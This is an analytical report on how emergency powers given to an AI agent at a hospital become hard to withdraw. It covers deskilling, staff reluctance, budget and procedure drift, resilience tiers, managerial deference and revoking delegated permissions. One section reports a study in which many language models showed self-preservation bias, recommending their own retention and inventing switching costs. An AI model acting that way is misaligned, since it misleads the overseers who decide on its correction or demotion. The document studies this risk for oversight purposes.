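*D* is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. The first term is learning, which happens at rate α and only on the tasks people still do themselves, 1 − *D*. Learning is fastest at middling levels of skill, since experts have little left to learn and the model assumes that people with almost no skill have too little to build on. The constant ε, which the paper sets at 0.01, allows a little learning even at zero skill. The second term is forgetting, which happens at rate β and increases with *D*.

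The second equation describes the change in delegation:

d*D*/d*t* = γ(*K* − *H*)(1 − *D*)*D* + δ*D*(1 − *D*)*D̄*

Here *K* is the AI's capability, not the cost of unwinding commitments as in the cost formula, and *D̄* is the average delegation among other people. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are (at a pace set by γ) and when others around them delegate (at a pace set by δ). In these equations, delegating lowers people's skill, which widens the AI's lead over them, so they delegate still more.

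The hospital skips the gradual part, because management hands over all the routing on day 1. With *D* fixed at 1, the learning term vanishes and skill follows a simple exponential decline:

*H*(*t*) = *H*(0)·exp(−β*t*)

The first row of this table applies the paper's rate for medicine, β = 0.02 a week, to the hospital's staff. The other rows change one assumption at a time.

| Loss of skill by | Day 5 | Day 30 | Day 90 |
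|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.02, all tasks delegated | 1% | 8% | 23% |
| β = 0.02, 80% of tasks delegated, no learning | 1% | 7% | 19% |
| β = 0.037, all tasks delegated | 3% | 15% | 38% |

The last row corrects the paper's estimate of the rate. The paper applies β = −ln(1 − decline)/*t* to the 21% fall in Poland over 12 weeks and gets 0.02, which is right only if the doctors delegated everything. They used AI in 734 of the 1,382 colonoscopies after installation, or 53%, and dividing by that share raises β to about 0.037. The true share delegated is harder to determine, because a doctor who uses the software still handles the camera and looks at the screen. But the calculation also assumes that AI caused the entire Polish fall, and the Norwegian results suggest a lasting rate close to zero.

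Even at the fastest of these rates, staff lose only 3% of their skill by day 5 and 15% by day 30. So if the hospital finds in the first weeks that it cannot run the laboratory without the agent, the causes must lie mostly in staffing, procedures and software: who still has the job of routing orders, whether the old forms and phone lists still exist, and which systems now depend on the agent's output. By day 90 the evidence is too weak to say whether skill loss matters much, since the estimates range from no loss to more than a third.

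### Weaknesses of the model

*The enrichment paradox* estimates each of its forgetting rates, for exam performance, endoscopy, finding one's way without GPS and flying, from a single observed decline. An exponential curve can always be fitted exactly through one such point, so the data could not have contradicted it. The paper acknowledges that these estimates have "zero degrees of freedom". Some of the points are also doubtful. For aviation, the paper treats an experiment in which 38% of pilots failed certain tasks as evidence of a 38% fall in skill, spread over about 240 months of flying with autopilot.

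The paper's larger test uses 102 mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with internet adoption as the measure of delegation. The equation for skill fits the scores closely with three parameters. Scores tended to fall more steeply in countries where more people went online, but many other things changed in schools over those two decades, and the paper states that the fit cannot establish a cause. The scores also provide no test of the model's distinctive predictions, which are sudden collapse and slow recovery.

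The sudden collapse comes from a simulation. In the equations as written, the state in which people keep their full skill remains stable until the AI's capability reaches 1. The threshold of about 0.85 appears when the researchers simulate 100 people with random variation, because chance pushes some of them into dependence earlier. Depending on the settings, the threshold ranges from about 0.82 to 0.92. The paper reasonably calls this a hypothesis that follows from the model, not an established fact.

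Recovery is nearly impossible in the model because learning is proportional to *H* + ε, so a person at zero skill learns about 25 times more slowly than one at half skill, whatever the training. The model treats someone who has forgotten how to route laboratory orders exactly like someone who never learned. Real people relearn faster than they first learned, as Margondai and colleagues point out, citing research that goes back to the 19th century. In the paper's own test, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.25 made recovery nearly three times faster, so the prediction depends heavily on a number that nobody has measured for an organisation.

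Slow relearning can do harm even when the loss of skill is temporary. Margondai and colleagues object to their own use of the relearning research on the grounds that staff have no time to relearn during an emergency. A technician who needs a week to relearn the work cannot help with blood samples that arrive this afternoon. That week is part of the hospital's lock-in cost.

*The enrichment paradox* also simulates a rule that reserves some tasks for people working without AI. At an AI capability of 0.9, human skill settles at 0.159 without the rule and at 0.305 when people do 20% of tasks unaided. The paper correctly describes this as preserving 92% more capability, but 0.305 is still less than a third of the maximum and below the 0.5 that the paper treats as resilient. In the simulation, people have to do 40% of tasks unaided to pass that level, and skill then reaches only 0.528.

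These figures are for the long run. Over 90 days, based on the second row of the hospital table, the loss would be roughly 19% instead of 23%, before counting anything that staff learn from the practice. So the model gives little reason to think that a day of manual routing each week would keep the laboratory's staff fully ready. It may be worth doing for other reasons, since staff who regularly route some orders also stay informed about the laboratories and are less likely to start seeing the task as someone else's.

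### When people will not work without AI

Staff can lose the wish to work unaided faster than they lose the skill. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people. AI help improved results at first, but people who then had to continue without it did significantly worse and were more likely to give up. Because the trials were randomised, they are better evidence of cause than the colonoscopy studies. Liu attributes the effect to people having come to expect immediate answers. The tasks included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension, so the effect may be weaker for an experienced technician with a patient waiting, who has stronger reasons to persist.

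Evidence that some experienced professionals are unwilling to work without AI comes from a study by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. An earlier METR study had found that AI tools made experienced programmers take 19% longer over their tasks in early 2025. METR began the second study in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first. Each programmer listed the tasks they intended to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. By February 2026 METR judged the results unreliable, mainly because more programmers were declining to take part rather than do half their work without AI.

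Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part told METR that they had left out tasks they did not want to do without AI. One completed none of the tasks for which AI was not allowed. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. The participants had a median of ten years' experience in open-source programming, and nothing suggests that they had forgotten how to program.

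Money probably played a part. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it accepts that this made people choosier, although it thinks their higher expectations of AI mattered more. It doesn't count how many refused because of AI. Refusing may also have been sensible. One programmer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours and that would take 20 hours by hand. If that estimate is right, the programmer wanted to avoid giving up the time AI would save. Reluctance adds to lock-in only when it makes people do the old job worse than they used to, or refuse work they once accepted at the same pace and pay. METR's results cannot distinguish that kind of reluctance from a sensible wish to keep the benefits of AI.

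The selection problem would also affect any trial of the hospital's fallback. If the laboratory manager asks technicians to route some orders by hand and lets them choose which, they will tend to pick the simple ones. The fallback will then look better than it is, and management will underestimate how much demoting the agent would disrupt the work. METR had a similar problem. It thinks its estimates of AI's benefit, a time saving of 18% among returning programmers and 4% among new ones, are probably too low because the tasks where AI seemed likely to help most never entered the study. Both estimates are also consistent with no saving at all. The hospital could avoid the problem by drawing the trial orders at random from all incoming orders, though it would then have to make sure that staff complete them.

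In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what people do when they have to go without language models. They asked ten frequent users in South Korea, most of them students, to stop using the models for four working days. The participants wrote 200 diary entries at moments when they wanted to use a model, and then gave interviews.

Several participants put tasks off until the study was over or dropped them. Some accepted lower standards, such as sending a professor an email in imperfect English. Participants misjudged how long tasks would take, and one adjusted her schedule or worked overtime to keep up. Many were reluctant to ask another person for help because they expected to seem like a burden, and one preferred to switch to a different AI model instead. One participant said she would not have joined the study if a programming assignment had been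 due that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT.

Working without the AI also had some benefits. Participants understood their work better when they had to build the reasoning themselves, and they felt that the results were their own. Some who did ask colleagues found them more helpful than the AI. Oh and colleagues interpret the difficulties as signs that people had reorganised their work around instant help, not that they had lost skill.

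That interpretation fits the arithmetic on forgetting, but the study can't confirm it. It had no comparison group and didn't measure how well anyone worked, and the researchers chose people who already scored high on a dependence questionnaire. Four days is also too short to see whether the discomfort fades. The participants knew they would get their models back on the fifth day, so it was reasonable to postpone work until then. Laboratory staff could not postpone urgent blood tests, but they could let routine orders pile up if they expected management to restore the agent's powers, and the backlog would then give management a reason to do so.

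Margondai and colleagues predict that people may eventually experience their dependence as a preference, which they call "preference inversion". Someone in that state would see no problem to fix and would not ask for the old role back. Neither the programmers nor the diary-keepers clearly reached it. Many of the diary-keepers were uneasy about how much they relied on AI, and one called himself a developer who could not even catch a bug. It is also unclear from the studies how quickly this change happens. Liu found an effect within an experiment, while METR found that recruiting became harder over the months between its two studies, when the tools were also improving.

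### Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023

A sudden nationwide withdrawal had smaller effects than the diaries might suggest. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and Italians regained access four weeks later. ChatGPT had been public for only four months and was a chatbot that answered questions and wrote code on request, so we can't predict from this episode what withdrawing a modern agent would do. It is still useful because the ban came without warning and affected everyone at once, whether or not they were keen on AI.

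Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared programmers in Italy during its ban on ChatGPT with others in Austria, France and Spain. They used the public activity of more than 36,000 people on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They found no significant overall change in the amount or quality of Italian output. One exception was that Italians closed fewer "issues", meaning reported bugs and requests. Programmers with newer accounts produced slightly more during the ban. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT had been slowing them down with faulty answers or distracting them.

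The 2024 paper replaces an earlier version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), which reported that software releases dropped on the first two business days and then recovered quickly.

The comparison covers only four working days on each side of the ban. Italians could also get around the block with a virtual private network, which hides a user's location, and searches for such services jumped. GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code as the programmer types, stayed available throughout. And the main measure recorded whether someone produced anything on a given day, so it would miss a programmer who kept working but got half as much done. (A check that counted the amount of activity gave broadly similar results.)

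*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied the same ban over all four weeks, with 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal. It did find that Italian output fell by 6.4%, then returned to its earlier level after the ban. The loss was concentrated among the newest quarter of users, whose output fell by 15.2%. More experienced users showed no significant change.

Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the other study's short window, but that can't fully explain it, because their own estimate for the first week alone is a fall of about 8%. They counted how many projects, code changes and proposals each person produced, and they compared Italy with different countries than the other study did, which may explain more. One study found a gain for beginners and the other a loss, so it would be unwise to rely on either result.

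The studies agree that experienced programmers, who had learned their trade before ChatGPT existed, kept up most of their output when they suddenly lost access to it. On day 90 most of the hospital's laboratory technicians would be in the same position, because they routed orders by hand until three months earlier. A technician who joined on day 20 would not, because she has never done the job without the agent. How well the laboratory copes may therefore depend more on whether the hospital has moved its experienced technicians to other work than on how much they have forgotten.

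## How emergency workarounds become the normal procedure

The hospital's experienced technicians could probably take over laboratory orders from the agent on day 90 if their jobs still leave them free to do so. Whether they do depends on dozens of small decisions managers make before then about approvals, rotas, targets and paperwork, usually to manage that week's work. These decisions are invented, and the nearest real evidence comes from hospital staff who bypassed access controls and from US health insurance rules that outlasted the pandemic.

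### From skipped approvals to a closed process

On day 1 the hospital requires two people to approve every purchase and every order that the agent diverts to an outside laboratory. By day 4 the approvers get sixty requests a shift and have not rejected any, so they start approving them in batches. In the second week, management lets the agent divert orders immediately and sends the approvers a list each evening.

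An administrator could switch the approval rule back on in minutes, though the hospital would have to find staff with time to review the agent's decisions. Restoring the rule would not replace the reviews skipped while it was off. Managers who later want to know how often the agent's diversions were mistaken will have a long log of decisions, very few of which anyone checked.

Exceptional access had become routine at the Norwegian hospital in Rostad and Edsberg's study, and it too ended up with a log that nobody could audit. Yet health organisations are supposed to check such access for abuse and treat clear misuse as a data breach, according to *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*.

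The staff may have had good reasons, though. Some gave informative explanations, which Rostad and Edsberg used to identify access that people needed but could not get under the normal rules. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a Norwegian doctoral thesis that drew on audit data, interviews and observation, concludes that hospitals should fit access rules to how care works in practice. So frequent exceptions may mean that the normal rule is wrong. If the agent diverts the same 30 orders every night because one laboratory closes at ten, management should probably make that narrow permission permanent and let the rest expire.

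The Norwegian logs are good evidence that logging and a stated reason do not keep an exception rare. They are less informative about withdrawing an agent's powers, because clinicians chose to use the exception case by case, whereas management can grant or cancel an agent's powers in a single decision. The logs also don't show whether the hospital could have managed without the exceptions.

Staff are harder to restore than approvals. Suppose eight technicians routed orders before the attack, each handling 60 an hour by phone and paper. Orders peak at 360 an hour, so the hospital needs six technicians. On day 10 the laboratory manager sensibly moves two to typing up paper notes, because the agent has left them little to do. On day 40 one resigns, and the finance department doesn't replace her because it has frozen all hiring to pay for the recovery. On day 65 another goes to the blood bank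 for a year. The remaining four can route 240 orders an hour, two-thirds of the peak.

Meanwhile, results are coming back faster than before the attack. Management shortens the laboratory's target turnaround time to match, and surgeons start scheduling operations expecting results by noon. Finance gives the salary for the vacant technician post to the security team, which uses it to hire someone. Going back to the old arrangement would mean taking that money from a team that now needs it, and the laboratory would miss its new target even if it worked as well as it used to.

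In the third month someone updates the written procedure, changing "call the duty technician" to "submit the order to the agent". The old text is easy to restore if anyone kept a copy, but new staff have learned the job from the new version, and a technician who phones a laboratory is now breaking the rules. Finally, the hospital cancels the order line, throws out the paper forms and lets its phone-order agreement with the regional laboratory lapse.

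| Step | What it takes to reverse | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping approvals | Restoring the rule and finding approvers | Days |
| Moving technicians to other work | Recalling them and covering the work they leave | Days to weeks |
| Losing technicians altogether | Recruiting and training | Months |
| Resetting targets and budgets | Lowering expectations and winning the money back | Until the next budget |
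| Naming the agent in procedures | Reissuing the old text and retraining newer staff | Weeks |
| Closing the old process | Rebuilding phone lines, forms and agreements | Months |

The times are only plausible guesses, and a hospital that has kept its forms in a cupboard will do better. But closing the old process is hard to reverse, even though it looks like tidying up at the time. Cancelling a phone line that nobody has used for two months saves a little money and doesn't affect that day's service.

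### The temporary Medicare telehealth rules

Governments also keep emergency measures after the emergency ends. Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for older people and some disabled people. Before Covid-19, it generally paid for remote appointments only if the patient was at a rural facility and the clinician was on a narrow list (Medical Economics, 2026). The government waived these restrictions in 2020. Congress has repeatedly extended the waivers since then, often for short periods, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *Medicare Telehealth Waivers Extended Through 2027*, even though the official public health emergency ended in May 2023.

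One of these extensions ran out on 30 January 2026. On 3 February President Trump signed another, which keeps the temporary rules in place until 31 December 2027, when they will be nearly eight years old. The agency that runs Medicare then indicated that it would apply the rules as if they had never lapsed, according to the American College of Physicians' *Expiration of Medicare Telehealth Flexibilities*. Unless Congress acts again, Medicare will largely return to its pre-pandemic rules after 2027, according to *Medicare Telehealth Flexibilities Extended Through 2027* (Reiling and Via, 2026).

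The permission did end on its expiry date. But a medical practice that ignored the lapse and carried on with remote appointments had guessed right, while one that made other arrangements had wasted its effort. Fewer practices may prepare for the next deadline as a result. The hospital would teach its staff the same lesson if it let the agent's powers expire on day 30 and restored them on day 31.

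Congress has linked the extensions to its annual spending bills, according to the American Academy of Dental Sleep Medicine's *Congress Extends Telehealth Flexibilities Through 2027*. The February law also ended a partial government shutdown, so a legislator who wanted the telehealth rules to expire would have had to oppose a bill that reopened the government. Anyone at the hospital who wants to revoke the agent's powers could face a similar choice if those powers are one line in a monthly recovery plan that everyone needs to pass.

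It's not clear that any of this is lock-in. The law firm Garfunkel Wild's *New Telehealth Update* (2026) describes Medicare's telehealth coverage as "a core component of modern health care delivery". If that is right, the main harm from ending it would be the loss of its benefits, and Congress may be renewing the rules because they are good. Medical Economics also mentions practices that had built telehealth into their schedules, and having to rearrange those schedules would be a burden caused by lock-in. We would expect repeated renewal in either case.

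The comparison with an AI agent is also loose because the waivers only change what the government pays for. Doctors still see patients in person, so the old way of working is much better preserved than it is among the hospital's four technicians. The waivers are more useful as an example of a temporary arrangement left unresolved. The proposed CONNECT for Health Act would make the rules permanent, but the February law only postponed that decision. A hospital that keeps renewing its agent's powers may likewise never properly approve the new arrangement or rebuild the old one.

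### Shelby's AI Resilience Framework

The hospital needs a way to notice when it is losing its fallback. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, proposes a method for banks and other regulated firms in the UK. Most AI rules cover whether a system is safe, fair and well documented. Financial regulators have separate rules about whether a service can continue when one of its components fails. Shelby argues that a firm can satisfy the AI rules and still be in serious trouble under the continuity rules.

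Under this AI Resilience Framework, a firm lists every AI system that its important services rely on and rates each one on two scales. Criticality is how much the system contributes to the service and how badly its failure would disrupt it. Substitutability is how easily the firm could carry on without it, and has three classes:

- A *substitutable* system is one the firm could swap for another model or provider with acceptable time and effort.
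- A *degradable* system is one the firm could replace with a reduced or non-AI process, such as manual work or a fixed set of rules, while keeping disruption within a limit it has set in advance.
- An *irreducible* system has no workable fallback, so the service fails when the system does.

The two ratings place each system in one of four tiers.

| Tier | Criticality | Substitutability | Shelby's recommendation |
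|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Irreducible | Tell the board, plan an exit and work to make the system replaceable |
| 2 | High | Degradable or substitutable | Maintain the fallback and rehearse it |
| 3 | Low | Irreducible | Contain the system and watch for its spread into critical services |
| 4 | Low | Substitutable | Apply standard monitoring |

(A low-criticality system that is degradable has no place in these descriptions. It presumably belongs in Tier 4.)

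Before the attack, the hospital's agent was probably in Tier 4, since analysts could have read the security alerts in whatever order they arrived. On day 1 management knowingly makes the agent critical by giving it the laboratory orders. That puts it in Tier 2, because eight technicians can still take over. On day 10 six can, which is just enough.

On day 40 the resignation leaves five technicians, who can route 300 orders an hour, 60 fewer than the peak of 360. If the hospital can't tolerate a backlog at peak times and can't quickly recall the two technicians who are typing up notes, its agent is now in Tier 1. Nobody decided to put it there. A technician took a better job and a finance officer applied a general freeze on vacancies, and neither had any reason to think about AI.

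Shelby gives a similar example, in which a firm uses a chatbot to answer customers' first questions. The chatbot is in Tier 2 as long as the firm's call centre has enough staff to take over. Managers may be tempted to cut the call centre below that level, which would "silently move the dependency toward Tier 1". In another example, a firm replaces fixed rules for monitoring payments with a machine-learning model. The model is in Tier 1 if the firm has shut down the old rules and has no other way to do the work.

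The hospital's emergency plan could still list "manual routing by laboratory technicians" as the fallback on day 65, because that was true when someone wrote the plan. Shelby calls such a fallback "fictional" and argues that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". People count as a fallback only if the firm still employs enough of them, they can still do the work without the AI, and they practise often enough to stay ready. Otherwise the system is irreducible, even if the plan lists a fallback. The hospital's plan would be more useful if it listed "six technicians, available within an hour", since anyone could check that against the rota.

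Shelby also wants firms to set limits on errors as well as downtime, because an AI system can keep responding promptly while its answers get worse. The hospital's agent might keep routing every order within seconds but send more and more of them to the wrong laboratory. Unless managers have decided how many errors are too many, they may not know when to call on the technicians.

Before using the framework for demotion, the hospital needs to change it to assess whether the agent's emergency role is degradable. The framework covers the loss of an AI system, for example when a provider fails, and a second provider would solve that problem. But a second agent would need the same emergency powers as the first, so a hospital with two interchangeable agents and no technicians would be in Tier 2 and still couldn't demote either agent.

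Shelby proposes the framework and illustrates it with stylised examples, but does not test it in a firm. The ratings are also coarse. Shelby suggests that a numerical score for the time and effort of replacing a system would be better, and the hospital's lock-in cost is already a partial version of such a score.

### Formal and real authority

Hospital managers might notice that the agent has reached Tier 1 and still leave it there, even though they have the right to demote it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. In their theory, a human superior can always overrule a human subordinate, but if she knows much less than he does, she might choose something worse. She therefore approves what he proposes, and he has real authority even though she keeps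 the formal authority.

A simplified version of their model shows how strong this effect can be. Let *V* be the value to the manager of the best decision. She learns enough to identify it with probability *p*, at a cost of *cp*²/2. Her subordinate is informed with probability *q*, and his preferred choice gives her, on average, a fraction *a* of the full value. If she is uninformed and he is informed, she accepts his proposal, so:

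Manager's payoff = *pV* + (1 − *p*)*qaV* − *cp*²/2

She does best by choosing *p* = (1 − *aq*)*V*/*c*. The better informed her subordinate is, and the closer his aims are to hers, the less it is worth her while to learn. The chance that he makes the decision in practice is (1 − *p*)*q*. In this invented example, *V* is 100 and *a* is 0.8 throughout. (Aghion and Tirole let the subordinate choose how much to learn, but here *q* is fixed.)

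| | *q* | *c* | Manager is informed | Subordinate decides in practice | Manager's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human subordinate | 0.50 | 100 | 60% | 20% | 58 |
| AI agent | 0.95 | 100 | 24% | 72% | 79 |
| AI agent, overloaded manager | 0.95 | 200 | 12% | 84% | 77 |

The manager keeps the formal right to decide in all three rows. With the AI agent, she makes far fewer of the decisions herself and is better off for it, so deferring is reasonable. Being overloaded leaves her only about 2 units worse off, so she has little incentive to change it. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that increase a subordinate's real authority, and a hospital recovering from ransomware has a lot of both.

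The theory applies to an AI agent even if its aims differ only a little from the hospital's, for example because it routes orders for speed and the hospital also cares about cost. The agent doesn't need the ambitions of a human subordinate, who might steer decisions towards easier work or a better career.

Aghion and Tirole also describe "contingent delegation", in which a subordinate can act without asking first and the superior can overrule him later, but only at a high cost. She therefore does so only when his choice is bad enough to justify that cost. The hospital is in roughly this position after the second week, except that its cost of stepping in keeps rising, from 9 units of lock-in on day 5 to 1,100 on day 90. If we ignore the benefit of the agent's better routing, a pattern of mistakes that does 500 units of harm would justify demoting the agent on day 5 but not on day 90.

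Their theory is a mathematical one about firms, so it can only suggest what managers might do with an AI agent. Park (2026) applies the same distinction to AI in *Behavioural feasible set* and argues that a system can gain real authority by setting the options and framing the trade-offs, even if managers still sign off on every decision.

### The agent as adviser on its own demotion

On day 60 the laboratory manager wants to know what would happen if the agent stopped routing orders. The obvious source is the agent's own records, and the quickest way to get a report is to ask the agent to write it. The agent may then be the hospital's main source of advice on whether it can do without the agent.

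Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested how AI models handle a similar conflict of interest. They generated 1,000 scenarios in which an organisation is considering replacing one AI system with another that scores an average of 2 percentage points higher. Each model advised on every scenario twice, first as the installed system and then as its proposed replacement. The facts were identical, so an impartial adviser should have given the same answer both times.

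One study counted how often a model recommended keeping the installed system when it was that system, but recommended switching when it was the replacement. Of the 23 models, 13 did this in more than 40% of scenarios. The bias was worst when the two systems' scores were close. Biased models often cited switching costs and operational risks that the scenario had not mentioned when they were the installed system, but dismissed the same costs as negligible when they were the replacement. The bias persisted even when keeping the old system was an explicit security risk.

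Invented switching costs would do a lot of damage at the hospital, because managers would use the agent's estimate to decide whether to demote it. Suppose the agent's expected harm on day 90 is 35 units a day, which is above the break-even of 32.2, so the hospital should demote it. If the agent reports a lock-in cost above 1,350 units, about 23% more than the true 1,100, the break-even rises above 35 and managers leave the agent in place.

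The rate varied widely between models. It was 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It rose from 20.3% for GPT-5.1-Chat to 61.3% for its successor, GPT-5.2-Chat, so a hospital can't assume that an upgrade will give more impartial advice. Models generally did better when they reasoned more before answering. One version of Qwen3-30B without extended reasoning had a rate of 76.6%, compared with 33.2% for a version with it. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

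"Self-preservation" may also be too strong a term for what Migliarini and colleagues measured. A model can score high by overselling itself as the replacement as well as by resisting removal, and both could come from overplaying an assigned role. The motive makes little difference to the hospital if the advice is slanted. A bigger problem with applying the result is that the test was about replacement, whereas a demoted agent keeps running. The bias was weaker when the researchers described the new system as a continuation of the old one, so demotion might also produce less of it.

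Even an impartial agent would be a poor judge of how much its demotion would disrupt the work. Its records show how well it has routed orders since day 1, but the disruption also depends on how well the technicians would route them now. The agent has no data on that, because they haven't been doing the job. It could truthfully report that it handles 360 orders an hour without a backlog, and a worried manager could easily take this to mean that nobody else can.

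The remedy is a source of evidence that does not depend on the agent. The hospital has its turnaround records from before the attack, its personnel files show where the eight technicians are now, and the outside laboratories know which orders reached them. A trial of manual routing would provide the remaining evidence. In the model of the manager and her subordinate, ready access to this evidence makes it easier for her to learn. If it lowers *c* from 100 to 50, the manager is informed 48% of the time instead of 24%, and the agent's share of the decisions falls from 72% to 49%. Her payoff rises only from 79 to 82, though, so she may not think the access worth arranging in the middle of a crisis. Management would do better to assign someone to arrange it when it first grants the powers.

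A second AI model's opinion could help, but less than it might seem to. The second model will repeat the first agent's mistakes if it works from that agent's report. Park also points out that vendors build value judgements into their models through training, and that customers can't remove these by rewording their requests. In experiments comparing a version of Meta's Llama before and after this training, the trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances called for it. Two models from one vendor may therefore make the same value judgements.

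The hospital could use Migliarini and colleagues' method by asking a model for advice twice, once as the agent that might lose its powers and once as an adviser to the technicians who would take over. Managers should ignore both answers if they differ, and still check the figures if they agree. Park cites economic research on a more adversarial approach, in which advocates for each side compete and the loser can appeal. One person could argue for demotion on day 90 and another against it. The laboratory manager can argue for keeping the agent, but she shouldn't also judge the dispute, because she now needs the agent to meet her turnaround target.

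## How other software comes to depend on the agent

Even if the hospital has six technicians ready to route laboratory orders on day 90, demoting the agent could disrupt the laboratory. Over three months the agent has set up automatic jobs, passed permissions to other programs and supplied them with data. Some of those programs may keep using the emergency powers after management has withdrawn them from the agent. Others may stop working because they need something that only the agent provided.

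Most of the research on this problem dates from the second half of 2026. Much of it studies AI agents directly, but uses prototypes under controlled conditions, and none of it involves a temporary grant of emergency powers.

### What the agent leaves in other systems

The examples in this table are invented.

| What the agent leaves | At the hospital | Possible problem after demotion |
|---|---|---|
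| Credentials | A token that lets a courier-booking program place orders | The program keeps placing them |
| Scheduled jobs | A nightly job that diverts orders after ten o'clock | The job keeps running |
| Queued messages | Account resets waiting for a server that is offline | The resets happen when the server returns |
| Reservations | 40 test slots at a regional laboratory | Another program confirms them |
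| Sub-agents | A helper that schedules tests | It keeps powers it should lose, or loses powers it should keep |
| Configuration changes | A network rule that isolates one ward's machines | The rule stays and nobody remembers why |
| Data that programs expect | A status file that ward screens read every five minutes | The screens show old information |

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses "carrier" for anything that can keep, pass on or exercise authority, including credentials, timers, queued messages, reservations and delegated tasks. The list does not include configuration changes or data that other software expects from the agent. A network rule stays in force without further authority, and a status file carries no authority.

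*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) recommends fixed clean-up rules for ending an agent: cancel its unfinished requests, revoke its tokens, close its sessions and save a final audit record. These rules are sensible, but an administrator who followed them would still have to find the network rule and the status file separately.

### Why nobody may have the full list

An ordinary program follows steps written in advance, so its developers can usually work out which systems it touches. An agent chooses many of its steps while it runs. Sharma and Shah (2026) write in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* that an agent asked to investigate a failed software release, for example, can end up reading files, starting programs, opening network connections, using credentials and changing configurations. They add that ordinary activity logs may record every call without showing which delegation each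 action came from.

An agent's access can also grow without anyone changing its code. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent approved only to read a calendar, which later gains access to email, files or payments because someone has added a tool. The paper recommends a new approval whenever this happens. In an emergency, staff may add tools quickly and skip that approval.

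Different people have the remaining information. Staff at the regional laboratory know about the reserved slots, the network team knows about the isolation rule, and whoever built the ward screens knows about the status file. Reading a file usually doesn't require the agent's permission, so the agent may have no record of who reads it.

Deleting the agent's own data will not be enough either, because its earlier actions may have left information in files, messages or outside services. Existing tests of deletion in agents do not check for this, according to *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of ways to make AI systems forget.

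### Cutting off too many agents, or too few

If the hospital tried to avoid the problem by cutting off the agent and everything it ever authorised, it could wrongly cut off software that another manager had authorised independently. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026) make this point in *VERA*, which proposes a system for withdrawing delegations between AI agents.

They represent delegations as a network of arrows, each running from a party that gives authority to one that receives it. An agent has authority if at least one unbroken path leads to it from a source of authority. When someone withdraws delegation *e* from network *G*, the agents that should lose authority are:

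*T*(*e*, *G*) = reach(*G*) ∖ reach(*G* ∖ {*e*})

Here reach(*G*) is the set of agents with a path from some source of authority, and ∖ means "leaving out". The target therefore contains every agent that had a path before the withdrawal and has none afterwards, because all its paths went through the withdrawn delegation.

Suppose two sources at the hospital can authorise software to act on laboratory orders. One is hospital management, which made the emergency grant, and the other is the laboratory manager, who has that power in normal times. The delegations are:

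- Management authorises the agent.
- The agent and the laboratory manager each authorise a scheduler, which picks a time for every test.
- The scheduler authorises a notifier, which tells wards when to expect results.
- The agent authorises a courier agent, which books vans.
- The courier agent authorises an intake agent, which belongs to the regional laboratory and accepts orders there.

On day 90 management withdraws its delegation to the agent. The agent, the courier agent and the intake agent have no other path to a source, so all three should lose their power over laboratory orders. The scheduler still has the laboratory manager's authority, and the notifier has it through the scheduler, so both should carry on. (Sorting security alerts is a separate permission, which the agent keeps.)

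| | Agent | Courier agent | Intake agent | Scheduler | Notifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct target | Cut off | Cut off | Cut off | Keeps authority | Keeps authority |
| Cut off everything downstream | Cut off | Cut off | Cut off | Cut off | Cut off |
| Cut off everything downstream inside the hospital | Cut off | Cut off | Keeps authority | Cut off | Cut off |

Cutting off everything downstream stops two agents that should have kept running, the scheduler and the notifier, which is an over-revocation of two. If the cutoff stops at the hospital's own boundary, the intake agent at the regional laboratory keeps a power it should have lost, which adds an under-revocation of one. Liu and colleagues base this boundary on existing practice, in which each organisation usually administers revocation only within its own systems.

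If an administrator revokes too much access, legitimate work is interrupted and somebody will probably complain within hours, whereas revoking too little may go unnoticed until an agent uses the power it should have lost. A nervous administrator who doesn't know the whole network therefore has a reason to revoke too little.

Under VERA's rule, one path is enough to keep a program running. If hospital policy required both management and the laboratory manager to approve the scheduler, management's withdrawal should stop it, but the formula would keep it running. Liu and colleagues state that such policies need a different target. The answer is also exact only for the delegations the system has recorded. If the agent gave a password to a program informally, that program isn't in *G*.

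### Why two withdrawals need one calculation

Suppose the laboratory manager also withdraws her delegation to the scheduler on day 90, because she wants to set it up afresh. Two administrators each check one of the withdrawals against the network as it stood that morning. The first finds that management's withdrawal affects the agent, the courier agent and the intake agent. The second finds that the laboratory manager's affects nobody, because the scheduler still has a path through the agent.

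If the hospital simply combines these answers, it will conclude that the scheduler and the notifier will keep running. That conclusion is wrong because each administrator counted on the path that the other is removing. With both delegations gone, neither program can reach any source.

The correct method is to remove the whole set of withdrawn delegations, *R*, and then see who is left:

*T*(*R*, *G*) = reach(*G*) ∖ reach(*G* ∖ *R*)

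The administrators can also handle the withdrawals one after the other, provided the second starts from the network as the first left it. The error occurs when both calculate from the network as it was before either withdrawal. The end of an emergency is a likely time for this error, because several managers may be withdrawing permissions on the same day.

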